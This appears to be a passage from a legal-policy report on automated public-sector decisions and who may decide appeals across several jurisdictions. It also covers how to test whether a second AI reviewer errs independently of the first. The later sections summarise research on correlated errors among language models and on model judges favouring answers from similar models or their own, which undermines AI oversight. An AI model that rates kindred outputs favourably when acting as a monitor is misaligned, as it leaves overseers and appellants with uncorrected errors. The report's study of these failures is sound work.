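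According to the draft's explanatory memorandum, authorities were expected to automate simple, standardised cases at first instance, such as certificates or routine benefit decisions that a system can verify against existing data. Ms Novak's application looks like one of these cases, but it is no longer simple once someone asks what the payment was for.

Sharp and colleagues criticise how the draft was introduced, as a rider to an unrelated bill on cooperation between municipalities. Because members of parliament proposed it rather than the government, it bypassed the usual consultation of ministries and the expert council that reviews government bills. Nobody carried out a data protection impact assessment, and Sharp and colleagues found that the text lacked the safeguards required by Article 22 of the GDPR.

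They also doubt that discretion is the right dividing line. Even where the authority has no choice of outcome, a decision on a building permit or citizenship can affect a person far more than a decision on the size of a fine. The drafters pointed only to Germany and Norway to support the line. The objection is good for first decisions but weaker for appeals, because the draft left every decision on a remedy to an official, whether or not it involved discretion.

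The bill reached its third reading, but the Chamber of Deputies did not vote on it before the elections of 3 and 4 October 2025. Handrlica no longer expects parliament to adopt it, though he thinks a similar rule will more than likely come eventually. For now, section 15a is not law, so it neither permits Czech authorities to automate first decisions nor bars them from automating appeals.

In Finland, an authority may automate a decision about a natural person only if that person can request rectification, or use a comparable remedy, free of charge. The reform's drafters intended a human to handle this request. The authority that made the decision normally considers it first, and the person can then appeal to an administrative court. An office that wants to automate therefore has to plan for staff to handle these requests, and it should count their time when it calculates the savings.

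Under the Hungarian code of 2016, a person had five days after learning of an automatic decision to ask the authority to decide the application again in full proceedings. This gave the person a proper examination of the case, including evidence the program had not used. But the same authority kept competence over the case, so the request amounted to reconsideration. Five days was also a very short time for someone who first had to work out what the program got wrong.

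German law has no express rule on automating the decision on an objection, the remedy that usually precedes a court action. Several German states have abolished objections in many fields. Where they remain, the office that made the decision can correct it first. If it does not, the next higher authority generally decides the objection, though in some cases the same authority does. Whoever decides must examine whether the original decision was expedient as well as lawful. If the original decision involved discretion, this review normally does too, and Section 35a would then rule out full automation. Where the law leaves no choice of outcome, the argument against automation is weaker, but the authority would still need a provision that permits it to automate objection decisions. A provision that permits automated housing decisions should not be enough unless its wording or purpose clearly extends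 to objections.

The French ban and the Czech draft rule out only decisions that software makes alone. An official may still sign what a program has drafted, so the ministry could comply with the wording and still carry out the kind of purely formal transfer described earlier. A reviewer has to use the tests in data-protection law to judge whether a human really decided.

### Human intervention under the GDPR and UK law

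Article 22(3) of the GDPR applies only where an automated decision rests on a contract or on consent. It requires the controller, the body that decides why and how to process the personal data, to offer at least human intervention, a chance to express a view and a way to contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, as it normally must for a public authority, Article 22 leaves the safeguards to that law. Ms Novak would therefore have to find her right to human intervention in the national statute that permits the automation.

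Even where she has this right, it gives her less than an appeal transferred to the ministry would. The person who intervenes acts for the controller, here the housing office, and the power to decide does not pass to the ministry. Article 22 does not suspend the decision in the meantime, bar anyone who chose or approved the system from intervening, or expressly require a fresh review of facts and law.

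The right to human intervention can even harm someone who mistakes it for an appeal. The GDPR normally gives a controller one month to respond to such a request. Suppose the office serves the refusal on 5 March, and Ms Novak asks for human intervention the next day. The office may answer on 2 April and still be on time, but her 15-day appeal period ended on 20 March. Unless national law provides otherwise, she should file the appeal as well. An authority that offers human intervention should state in the same letter that the appeal deadline continues to run.

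Section 80 of the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the country's version of these rules, replacing Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The old article broadly prohibited significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with narrow exceptions. The new articles are more permissive and rely on safeguards, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. They took effect on 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator, opened a consultation on new guidance on 31 March.

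Article 22A of the official text, *Automated individual decision-making*, defines a decision as based solely on automated processing if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. Article 22B restricts such decisions when they use especially sensitive data, such as health data. Article 22C lists the safeguards. A summary for businesses, *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, describes them as information about the decision, the chance to make representations and to challenge it, and human intervention. Article 22D lets the government add detail by regulation.

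Article 22C again makes the controller responsible for the intervention. For a disability benefit claimant, the intervention is therefore closest to the department's internal reconsideration and does not replace the tribunal. Benefits law gives the claimant the right to appeal whether a person or a program made the decision.

Human review has two functions, according to the London Office of Technology and Innovation's *Humans in the lead* (2026). A reviewer's part in the original decision determines whether that decision was solely automated, and human review afterwards is a duty under data-protection law. In both cases the review must be more than a token gesture, much as under the EU guidelines of 2018. The definition in Article 22A is also a useful test of an appeal body's own work, even where the Article does not strictly apply. If nobody at the ministry had a meaningful part in deciding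 an appeal, the ministry has automated that decision, even if an official signed the letter.

### Impact levels in Canada and high-risk systems in the EU

Canada's federal government ties human involvement to the seriousness of the decision. Under the Treasury Board's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in effect since 2019, a department uses a questionnaire to assign a planned system one of four impact levels, ranging from Level I, where the effects are slight, brief and reversible, to Level IV, where they are very serious and irreversible.

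| Impact level | Human involvement in the decision |
|---|---|
| I and II | Software may decide without direct human involvement |
| III and IV | Humans must intervene at set points, and a human must take the final decision |

The directive is an internal rule for federal departments, not a statute. It requires them to tell people which remedies they have, but the law governing the benefit determines whether they can appeal and who hears the appeal. The directive's levels alone do not rule out letting software decide a low-impact appeal. A department could leave the refusal of a housing allowance to software if it scored the decision at Level II, but not at Level III. Since 300 euros a month matters much more to some applicants than to others, a department that scores the average case will misjudge the cases most likely to lead to an appeal.

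The EU's AI Act also classifies systems by risk, and its high-risk category includes those that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for essential benefits. Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it), and disregard or reverse the output. Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision based on such a system the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

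Neither article creates a right of appeal or requires a second authority. An official who oversees a system under Article 14 is part of the first decision, so Ms Novak still needs somebody else to hear her appeal. An explanation under Article 86 could show her that the system counted the leave payment as income before she has to state her grounds, but the article does not require the explanation to arrive within 15 days.

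An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it covers only high-risk systems, so an appellant would be unwise to rely on it before December 2027.

### Automated evaluative decisions in Australia

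Australia now allows software to make decisions of a kind that German law reserves for officials. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for people with a permanent and significant disability. A bill that the government introduced on 14 May 2026 lets the chief executive officer (CEO) of the agency that runs the scheme use computer programs to take administrative action, including "evaluative determinations". The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) defines these as exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind, such as being satisfied that a claim meets the requirements.

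The bill is now in force as Act No. 66 of 2026, according to the Federal Register of Legislation's entry for the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026). The newsletter abilityNEWS reports that it received assent on 20 August. The July version of the memorandum from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing set the automation rules to start on the seventh day after assent, which was 27 August. The Senate made late changes, but the department's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) includes none on automation.

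A program may make an evaluative determination only under a "standard operating procedure instrument". In this public document, the CEO in effect turns part of a discretion into fixed rules by listing particular circumstances and the outcome that must always follow from each. The circumstances must be objective enough for a program to establish, and any case that fits none of them goes to a human. In the department's example, a program could approve a low-value item of assistive technology if it costs less than a set amount, appears on a pre-approved list and is consistent with the participant's plan.

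The government's main reason is volume. The agency processes more than 660,000 claims a day, many already with the help of computers, and the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing considers it impossible to do this by hand. The government also wants clear legal authority for the practice and more consistent decisions. The Act itself allows automation under only a few provisions, mainly on claims and payments. The minister can add others by an instrument that parliament may reject, but must first be satisfied that it is appropriate to automate any evaluative determinations.

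Critics object to the breadth of this power. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission from the Human Technology Institute in Sydney, write that they know of no Australian precedent for expressly automating discretionary decisions. They compare two hypothetical benefits. If a benefit goes to everybody whom a database lists as a citizen, a program can check eligibility as well as an official can. If it goes to citizens at risk of poverty, somebody has to judge that risk from their circumstances. A program that sorts people into fixed categories will miss the unusual cases that discretion exists for. They would allow software to exercise discretion where this clearly benefits the person. People with Disability Australia goes further in *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)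 Bill* (2026) and asks parliament to prohibit automated decision-making.

The government and its critics are partly talking about different kinds of decisions. Checking whether a claim arrived in time requires the CEO to be "satisfied", so it counts as evaluative in law, but hardly anyone would insist that a person do it. The government's examples are mostly of this type. But the critics are right that the minister's power extends well beyond these examples. The safeguard is the CEO's own opinion that the circumstances are objective enough. The CEO must publish a proposed instrument seven days before making it, which leaves disability organisations little time to find a flaw.

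The Act neither adds nor removes rights of review. A participant who could have challenged a decision by an official can challenge the same decision by a program, first inside the agency and then before the Administrative Review Tribunal.

The Act treats whatever a program does as the CEO's own action, so that somebody remains responsible. But section 100(5A) bars a decision-maker who was involved in a decision from conducting its internal review. Taken literally, this would stop the CEO from reviewing any automated decision, including the many that the CEO never saw. Brennan and colleagues feared in May that this would restrict internal review. According to the August memorandum, section 59B(6) removes the obstacle by allowing the CEO to review such decisions personally.

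This resolves the legal question but does not make the review independent. The CEO authorises the program and signs the instrument with its rules, and may not delegate either task, so few people in the agency have a greater interest in the program being right. The agency should therefore give internal reviews to an official who had no part in the program, and the CEO should use section 59B(6) only where the law offers no other route.

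The Act's list of provisions open to automation does not include the one on internal review. But the minister may add any provision of the Act to the list, and the memorandum mentions no exception for reviews. On that wording, a future instrument could let a program decide some internal reviews, if the instrument could reduce them to fixed circumstances and outcomes. Parliament could still reject the instrument, but the Act's protection is much weaker than the French ban, which no minister can lift.

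The CEO can also replace an automated decision that is not "correct or preferable", with effect from the day of the original decision. This power resembles Slovenia's substitute decision, but participants cannot insist on its use. Brennan and colleagues point out that the CEO has no duty to consider every request. The CEO also cannot delegate the power, so all requests have to go through one office. The department suggests that participants who suspect a data error use the agency's complaints procedure. A complaint does not secure a new decision, so they should also ask for a review.

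In Australia, an appellant has to show that the decision itself was wrong or unlawful. A program's decision is not invalid merely because the CEO failed to take reasonable steps to ensure that the program acts lawfully, or because the agency failed to tell the person that a program decided. The government argues that thousands of payments a day would otherwise be in doubt. Under French law, however, a decision that omits the required notice is void.

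The most serious threat to appeals may come from outside these provisions. The agency is introducing I-CAN, an assessment tool that generates support plans. According to Brennan and colleagues, staff will not be able to change these plans and can only request another assessment with different inputs. An agency spokesperson said the tool was not an automated system because trained assessors carry out the assessments. Brennan and colleagues reply, rightly, that involving a person makes a decision less automated only if that person has real power over the result.

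They also understand from the department's consultation papers that the assessment will count only as an input into a reviewable decision, not as one itself. The tribunal could then no longer change the plan itself and could only order the agency to reassess the person. A participant would have an independent human reviewer, but the new decision would come from the same tool. An independent review of the new law, due to begin in October 2027, must examine its effect on review and appeal rights.

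### Who may decide the appeal

The table shows the law as of October 2026. "Human" means that software may not decide alone, but the person deciding might still use it.

| Law | Status | Automated first decision | Who may decide the appeal or other remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Article 47 of the 1978 Act | In force | Yes, with notice, explanation and no sensitive data | A human, in the same authority or a higher one |
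| Germany, section 35a and objection procedure | In force | Yes, if a provision permits it and there is no discretion or margin of assessment | Usually the next higher authority; no general permission to automate its decision |
| Finland, 2023 rules | In force | Yes, under rules that people wrote in advance | A human, normally in the same authority, then a court |
| Hungary, general procedure code | 2016 wording; check the current text | Yes, if a law allows it and no weighing is needed | The same authority, in full proceedings on request |
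| Czech Republic, current code | In force | No provision for it | The ordinary appeal authority, through its officials |
| Czech Republic, draft section 15a | Not adopted | Would have allowed it without discretion | Would have required an official for every remedy |
| EU, Article 22 GDPR | In force | Only with a legal basis and safeguards, or under a contract or consent | Not regulated; human intervention comes from the controller |
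| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | In force since 5 February 2026 | Yes, with safeguards and limits on sensitive data | Not regulated; a benefit claimant can go to the tribunal |
| Canada, federal directive | In force | Levels I and II only | Not regulated; depends on the law governing the benefit |
| EU, AI Act, Articles 14 and 86 | High-risk duties postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Not regulated; requires human oversight | Not regulated |
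| Australia, NDIS amendments | In force | Yes, including evaluative decisions under fixed rules | An agency reviewer, possibly the CEO, then the tribunal; no express ban on automating the internal review |

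## Testing whether a second AI is independent of the first

Suppose the law lets the ministry use software to decide appeals, or at least lets an official start from a draft written by software. The ministry buys a second AI system to check the housing office's refusals. The second system helps appellants only if it gets cases right that the first got wrong. The ministry can measure this, and should do so before using the system on real appeals.

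Two systems err independently if an error by one makes an error by the other neither more nor less likely. If the second system is wrong in 10% of all cases, it should also be wrong in 10% of the cases the first got wrong. If it is wrong in more than 10% of those cases, the systems' errors are correlated, meaning they err on the same cases more often than they would by chance.

### What would have to be different

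| Shared element | How it can repeat Ms Novak's refusal |
|---|---|
| Model | The same model applies the same learned pattern to the payment |
| Training data | Two models learn from old files in which officials treated leave payments as salary |
| Instructions | Both systems follow a guideline to count every payment from an employer |
| Case data | Both systems read a register entry that labels the payment as salary |
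| Supplier | One company builds both products on the same component, or tests both on the same cases |
| Operator | The same office configures both systems and overlooks the same fault twice |

Full independence would require a difference in every row. An authority will rarely achieve that, because an appeal normally concerns the same file as the first decision, and models from different companies may have been trained on much of the same text.

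A second system that differs from the first in most rows may still repeat its error. Suppose the income register lists Ms Novak's leave payment as salary. The ministry chooses another model from another supplier, trained on other files, runs it on its own servers, and writes new instructions to ignore one-off payments. The second system follows these instructions correctly, but refuses the allowance because the register shows a salary payment. Five of the six elements are different, but the error remains because neither system had the payslip.

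### How many wrong decisions survive

The number of errors that two systems share depends on how often each is wrong and on how strongly their errors are correlated. For yes-or-no decisions, the probability that both are wrong is

p1 p2 + r √(p1(1−p1) p2(1−p2))

Here p1 and p2 are the error rates of the first and second systems, and r is the correlation of their errors. To calculate r, an evaluator scores each system 1 for every case it gets wrong and 0 for every case it gets right, then correlates the two columns of scores. The product p1 p2 is the rate of shared errors expected by chance, and the rest of the formula adds the shared errors beyond that rate.

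If two systems are each wrong in 10% of the same 1,000 cases and their errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the cases, which is 10. If the correlation is r = 0.6, both are wrong in 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064 of the cases, which is 64, where 0.09 is the square root of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9.

| Out of 1,000 cases | r = 0 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both systems wrong | 10 | 64 |
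| Only the first wrong | 90 | 36 |
| Only the second wrong | 90 | 36 |
| Both right | 810 | 864 |

The first system made 100 wrong decisions. An independent reviewer leaves 10 of them standing, and a reviewer with r = 0.6 leaves 64.

If the second system's answer simply replaced the first's, the ministry would end up with 100 wrong decisions in both columns of the table, because the second system would also replace correct decisions with wrong ones (90 when r = 0 and 36 when r = 0.6). Two equally accurate systems improve on one only if somebody resolves their disagreements. An official would have to look at 180 cases when r = 0, but only 72 when r = 0.6. The smaller number is not a sign of quality, since the systems disagree less partly because they make the same mistakes.

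All these figures assume every case is reviewed. If appeals were random, Slovenia's appeal rate of about 3% would bring only 3 of the 100 wrong decisions to review, and 97 to 99 would remain uncorrected whatever the value of r. People who are wrongly refused probably appeal more often than that, but hardly anyone appeals against a wrong grant.

### Separately written programs that failed together

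Engineers faced this problem with critical software long before anyone used AI in administration. They had separate teams write versions of the same program and ran them side by side, a method called N-version programming. On railways around Gothenburg in Sweden, for example, signals turned red if two programs disagreed. The expected gain in safety depended on the programs failing independently.

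Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. All worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

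The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right in 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 tests. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened in about 126 tests (calculated from the published test statistic). In two tests, eight programs failed.

In one pair, a program from Virginia failed 323 times and a program from California failed 936 times, including every time the Virginia program failed. The correlation between their failures is about 0.59. The California program would have caught none of the Virginia program's errors as its reviewer, while the Virginia program would have caught 613 of the California program's 936 errors, or about two thirds. The correlation is the same whichever program is the reviewer, so an authority also needs to know what share of the first system's wrong decisions the reviewer overturns.

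About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, a program could test whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring an angle and checking whether it was 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot one of these two possibilities. Similarly, a programmer turning the word "income" into code might forget one-off payments, and a second supplier's programmer may well forget them too. This experiment is more relevant to rule-based benefit software than the recent work on language models is.

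Supporters of N-version programming attacked Knight and Leveson's experiment, and the two responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing these critics of misdescribing it. Knight and Leveson had studied one small problem and concluded only that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicted. At NASA, Butler and Finelli also argued, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that independent failure should not be assumed without evidence. A supplier who promises that a separately developed product will make different mistakes should therefore have to show it.

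### Shared errors in large language models

Large language models are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and can read a file or draft a decision. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the mistakes of more than 350 of these models, using two public collections of their answers to multiple-choice questions. One collection covers 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other covers 71 models and 14,042 questions.

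In the smaller group of models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In the larger group, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. A different supplier is therefore weak evidence that a second model is different from the first.

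The 60% measures how often the models agree when both are wrong, while r depends on how often they are wrong on the same question, so the 60% should not be put into the formula as r = 0.6. Take 1,000 questions with four options each, and two models that each get 100 wrong. If both are wrong on the same 10 questions and always choose the same wrong option, they agree on 100% of their shared errors, but r is 0. If both are wrong on the same 64 questions and choose among the wrong options at random, they agree on only about 33% of their shared errors, but r is 0.6. In a yes-or-no case there is only one wrong answer, so the percentage is always 100%, whether or not the systems' errors are independent.

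When an authority decides an amount, it matters whether two systems make the same error. If the correct figure is 300 euros and one system awards 210 and the other 260, both are wrong, but the difference alerts an official to the problem. If both award 210, the wrong amount appears to be confirmed.

Kim and colleagues also studied a task closer to casework. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions in 1,800 pairings, and people rated 450 of those pairings. The researchers subtracted the human rating from each model's rating and correlated the differences across models. The correlation was about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies. It compares the sizes of rating errors, so it cannot be used directly as r for yes-or-no decisions. It may also be too high, because subtracting the same human rating from both models' ratings makes any quirk of the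 human rater look like an error the models share.

Two papers from 2026 measured r for right-or-wrong answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models choose the better of two responses where the correct choice was already known. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine models from seven families short reasoning tasks about sentences. An answer counted as correct if it matched the most common answer from 100 people who had already done the same task. The last column of the table applies the formula to each result, assuming that both systems are wrong in 10% of cases.

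| Models | Task | Mean r | Survivors among 100 wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | Better of two responses | 0.56 | 60 |
| Three Gemini models (Hossain and colleagues) | Better of two responses | 0.42 | 48 |
| Five smaller open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | Better of two responses | 0.20 | 28 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | Relation between two sentences, three possible answers | 0.39 | 45 |
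| The same nine models (Kohli) | More plausible of two explanations | 0.33 | 40 |

Open-weight models are models that anyone can download and run. The three models in the first row come from different companies and were right about 92% of the time. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would have.

Choosing a model from another company helped surprisingly little in both papers. Kohli found a mean correlation of 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different ones, and the three most strongly correlated pairs were all from different companies. Rewording the instructions hardly changed the result either, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the mean from 0.39 to 0.46. These changes were to the wording of the question, though. If the first system's instructions misstate the law, correcting them will remove errors.

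Adding more systems doesn't solve the problem. All nine models were wrong on 51 of Kohli's 1,000 items, and when all nine gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 9% of the time. If several systems agree on a refusal, an official should treat their agreement as much weaker evidence than the number of systems suggests.

A very low correlation can also mislead. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, pairs of one leading commercial model and one open-weight model had a mean r of only 0.07, but the open-weight models were wrong about 34% of the time and the six commercial models about 11%. At these rates, a commercial model making 1,000 decisions would get about 110 wrong. By the formula, an open-weight reviewer would miss about 48 of those and overturn about 292 of the 890 right decisions. Another commercial model, with an r of 0.44, would miss about 55 wrong decisions and overturn about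 55 right ones. The open-weight reviewer is far more independent, but it would find only about seven more errors and would overturn about 237 more right decisions.

None of this research used administrative files. It gives an authority good reason to doubt that a second model is independent, but the value of r for housing allowances in Slovenia is unknown until somebody measures it.

### When the reviewer sees the first answer

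In the studies of r, each model answered without seeing the others' answers. An appeal body normally sees the first decision. Seeing it may make a reviewing system less independent, especially if a similar model made that decision.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge whether 39 others had answered 8,707 difficult questions correctly, without giving the judges the solutions. They also measured how similar any two models were, using a score that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the models being judged. One Qwen model accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model did better on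 the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

The same paper compared 130 models at five levels of ability and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this. If the trend continues, replacing both systems with better ones will reduce the number of errors, but the two systems will share a larger proportion of those that remain. Goel and colleagues did not establish that similarity causes the favourable marks, because that would have required a way to make a model less similar without making it worse.

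Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested a situation closer to an appeal. Using 37 models and nine sets of problems, they showed a model a proposed solution and asked whether it was correct. Models were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or similar models. Checking by a model from another family improved results most, and self-checking least. One likely reason is that recent models already check their work while solving a problem, so a second check by the same model adds little.

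Checking helped most with logic puzzles and mathematics, where a solution can be easier to verify than to find, and least with tasks that required the model to know a fact. Whether Ms Novak's payment was a one-off is a question of fact, which a reviewer cannot answer by examining the office's reasoning more closely.

Models may prefer answers from similar models partly because the wording is familiar. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgments from four model families, none of which judged its own text. Each family supported answers from a related model more than the other three families did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Related text was also easier for the judging models to predict, and adjusting for this reduced the measured effect by 61%. This statistical association does not prove the cause.

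A model that gives its own answers high marks may be biased, or its answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the marks with reference judgments of the answers' quality. *Play Favorites* (2025) also controls for quality. It finds that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own output, while some weaker Claude models hardly did so and Llama 3 8B marked its own output down. A preference for one's own work is common but not universal, which is another reason to test the particular pair of systems an authority intends to use.

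### A test an authority can run

The ministry can test its second system on old cases. The test requires a sample of the first system's decisions, correct answers to those cases, and two runs of the second system. Neither supplier should choose the cases or decide the correct answers.

As in a comparison of human reviewers, the cases should be a random sample of all the first system's decisions, challenged or not, so that they include wrong grants. Kohli's estimates stabilized at about 200 items, but his models were wrong about a third of the time. If the first system errs in 10% of cases, 200 files contain only about 20 wrong decisions. A reviewer that overturned 12 of these would have a measured success rate of 60%, but the true rate could easily lie between 40% and 80%. With 1,000 files and about 100 wrong decisions, the range narrows to roughly 50% to 70%.

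To establish the correct answers, two officials should decide each case separately, without seeing the output of either system, and a third should resolve their disagreements. If each official spends half an hour per file, 1,000 files will take the two of them 1,000 hours in total. The officials must work from payslips and other original documents and, where necessary, ask the applicant. If they rely on the income register, they will classify Ms Novak's refusal as correct, and the test will miss the error that both systems share.

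Mistakes by these officials also distort r. Suppose the two systems are each wrong in 10% of cases and fully independent, but the officials get 2% of the answers wrong. Most of the officials' mistakes will look like errors that both systems share, and r will be about 0.12 instead of 0. Hossain and colleagues found that their result barely changed even when 10% of the reference answers were wrong, but their open-weight models made many more errors than a usable benefit system should. The ministry should set aside cases on which its officials cannot agree and report how many there were.

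In a blind run, the second system decides every case without seeing the first system's decision, reasons, scores or summaries. This measures how often both systems err on the same cases when neither influences the other.

The second system then decides the same cases again, with the first system's decisions and reasons in the files. This run takes place in a new session that retains nothing from the blind run. The difference between the two runs shows how strongly the first system's decisions influence the second system.

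Invented results for 1,000 cases could look like this:

| | Blind | First decision shown |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 40 | 65 |
| Only the first system wrong | 60 | 35 |
| Only the second system wrong | 40 | 20 |
| Both right | 860 | 880 |
| Share of wrong decisions overturned | 60% | 35% |
| Share of right decisions overturned | 4.4% | 2.2% |
| r | 0.39 | 0.68 |

The ministry calculates r by subtracting p1 p2 from the share of cases in which both systems are wrong, then dividing the result by the square root in the formula. In the blind run, the first system is wrong in 10% of cases, the second in 8%, and both in 4%, so r is (0.040 − 0.008) / √(0.09 × 0.0736), or 0.39.

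When the second system sees the first decision, it corrects wrong decisions for 35 people instead of 60. It also overturns fewer right decisions, which makes it look more careful. Its overall accuracy hardly differs between the runs, with 80 errors in one and 85 in the other, so a supplier who reported only accuracy could claim that showing the first decision does no harm. Given these results, the ministry should withhold the first decision from the second system until that system has produced its own answer.

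The results should be broken down by type of case, because an average can hide a group for which review achieves nothing. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 applicants received a leave payment, and both systems get all 30 wrong. If the systems err independently in the other cases, they share about 35 errors in total, and r is 0.28, which looks fairly harmless even though the second system corrects no errors for people in Ms Novak's position.

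Once the correct answers exist, the ministry can run two further checks with little extra work. It can use the first system as its own reviewer, which shows how much a different system adds beyond repetition. It can also change the order of the documents in each file, because a refusal that depends on which document comes first is unreliable. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, 55.4% of the verdicts changed when the two answers swapped places. The effect may be smaller for benefit files, which don't contain two competing answers.

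The research offers no value of r below which a second system counts as independent enough. The ministry has to decide what share of wrong decisions the reviewer must overturn and how many right ones it may overturn, and put both figures in writing before it sees any results. It should repeat the test whenever a supplier changes either model, since an update can unintentionally make the two systems more alike. A good result does not show whether the second system's reasons would be legally sound.

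### What a different model can repair

A second model can be useful when the first misreads a scanned payslip, overlooks an attachment or has learned an odd pattern from old files. A model with different training may well get the case right, and an official can then check the cases where the two disagree. The work of Lu and colleagues suggests that the gain will be largest when the two models come from different families and the second can check the result by calculation, for example by adding up a year's income.

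Using a different model for the review does not correct a record that is wrong for both systems. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, cite an argument that a decision based on "faulty or incomplete" data calls for an appeal that corrects the data. In Ms Novak's case, this means obtaining the payslip and changing the register entry, which would help her more than a review by a second, independent system that also lacked the payslip.

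The same applies to a fact that nobody has collected, or to a ministry guideline that misstates the statute and governs both systems. Such faults affect everyone in the same situation, so they can account for a large part of all wrong decisions even when each model performs well on the data it receives. Before the ministry pays for a second model, it should sort the wrong decisions from its test by cause. If most of them result from errors in the register, the money is better spent on correcting the register and on asking applicants what a payment was for.

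## Weighing an AI reviewer against a human one

The ministry's test of its second system measures only how well the system finds errors. An appeal body also has to hear the appellant, use any discretion the law leaves it, give reasons and answer for the result. Passing the test would therefore not settle whether an official should still decide appeals.

| Task | In Ms Novak's appeal | AI system | Human official |
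|---|---|---|---|
| Find errors | Notice that the register lists a leave payment as salary | Fast and thorough with what is in the file, but repeats false entries | Slower and less even, but can doubt an entry and ring the employer |
| Hear the person | Ask what the payment was for and consider the answer | Can ask and process the answer | Can listen and change her mind, if she has time |
| Use discretion | None on the income limit; some if she asks the office to waive a repayment | May apply the rule and set the circumstances aside | Weighs circumstances, sometimes including irrelevant ones |
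| Give reasons | Explain why the payment does or does not count | Fluent, but the text may not show what produced the result | May also leave out the real motive, but others can question her |
| Answer for the result | Correct a mistake and explain it | Cannot; the authority has to | Can, if she really made the decision |

How much each task matters varies from case to case. Ms Novak needs somebody to find one error and ask one question. A tenant who wants the office to waive a repayment because his wife is ill depends much more on discretion and on being heard.

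A reviewer may also need to look for errors the appellant did not raise. Pouperová (2026) explains in *Využití systémů umělé inteligence při výkonu působnosti v oblasti veřejné správy* that a Czech appeal authority must check in full whether a decision was lawful, whatever the grounds of appeal. This protects people who cannot say what went wrong. Software suits this work because it can check every point in every file.

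### Speed, backlogs and uneven officials

An AI system could decide Ms Novak's appeal on the day it arrives. Slovenian law allows the ministry two months, and a wait that long would cost her 600 euros in missing allowance.

Some backlogs also consist of the work that language models do fastest. At the end of the 2017 fiscal year, 75,084 cases at the US Social Security Administration (SSA) were waiting for a written hearing decision, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Decision-writing Backlog in the Office of Hearings Operations* (2019). That was almost four times the number in 2011 or 2012, though the backlog had since fallen to 51,754.

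The best argument for AI review is that it could help people who never appeal. If officials rechecked all 20,000 of the housing office's decisions each year at half an hour apiece, they would need 10,000 hours, or about six full-time posts. A second AI system could recheck them overnight and find some of the wrong refusals that people had accepted.

Human reviewers are also inconsistent. PublicSource, an American news outlet, reports an inspector general's estimate that the Social Security Administration (SSA) paid out 2 billion dollars in unjustified disability benefits over seven years. Judges who approved claims at higher rates than their colleagues awarded these benefits to about 25,000 people. A member of Congress blamed heavy caseloads and pressure to put quantity before quality.

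Irrelevant events may influence judges too. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a legal article on language models, cites research in which juveniles in Louisiana received longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. It also cites a finding that parole boards grant fewer requests as a session goes on and more after a meal, and a reply in which Weinshall-Margel and Shapard argue that the analysis overlooked other factors. The article's own tests found much more disagreement among people than among models.

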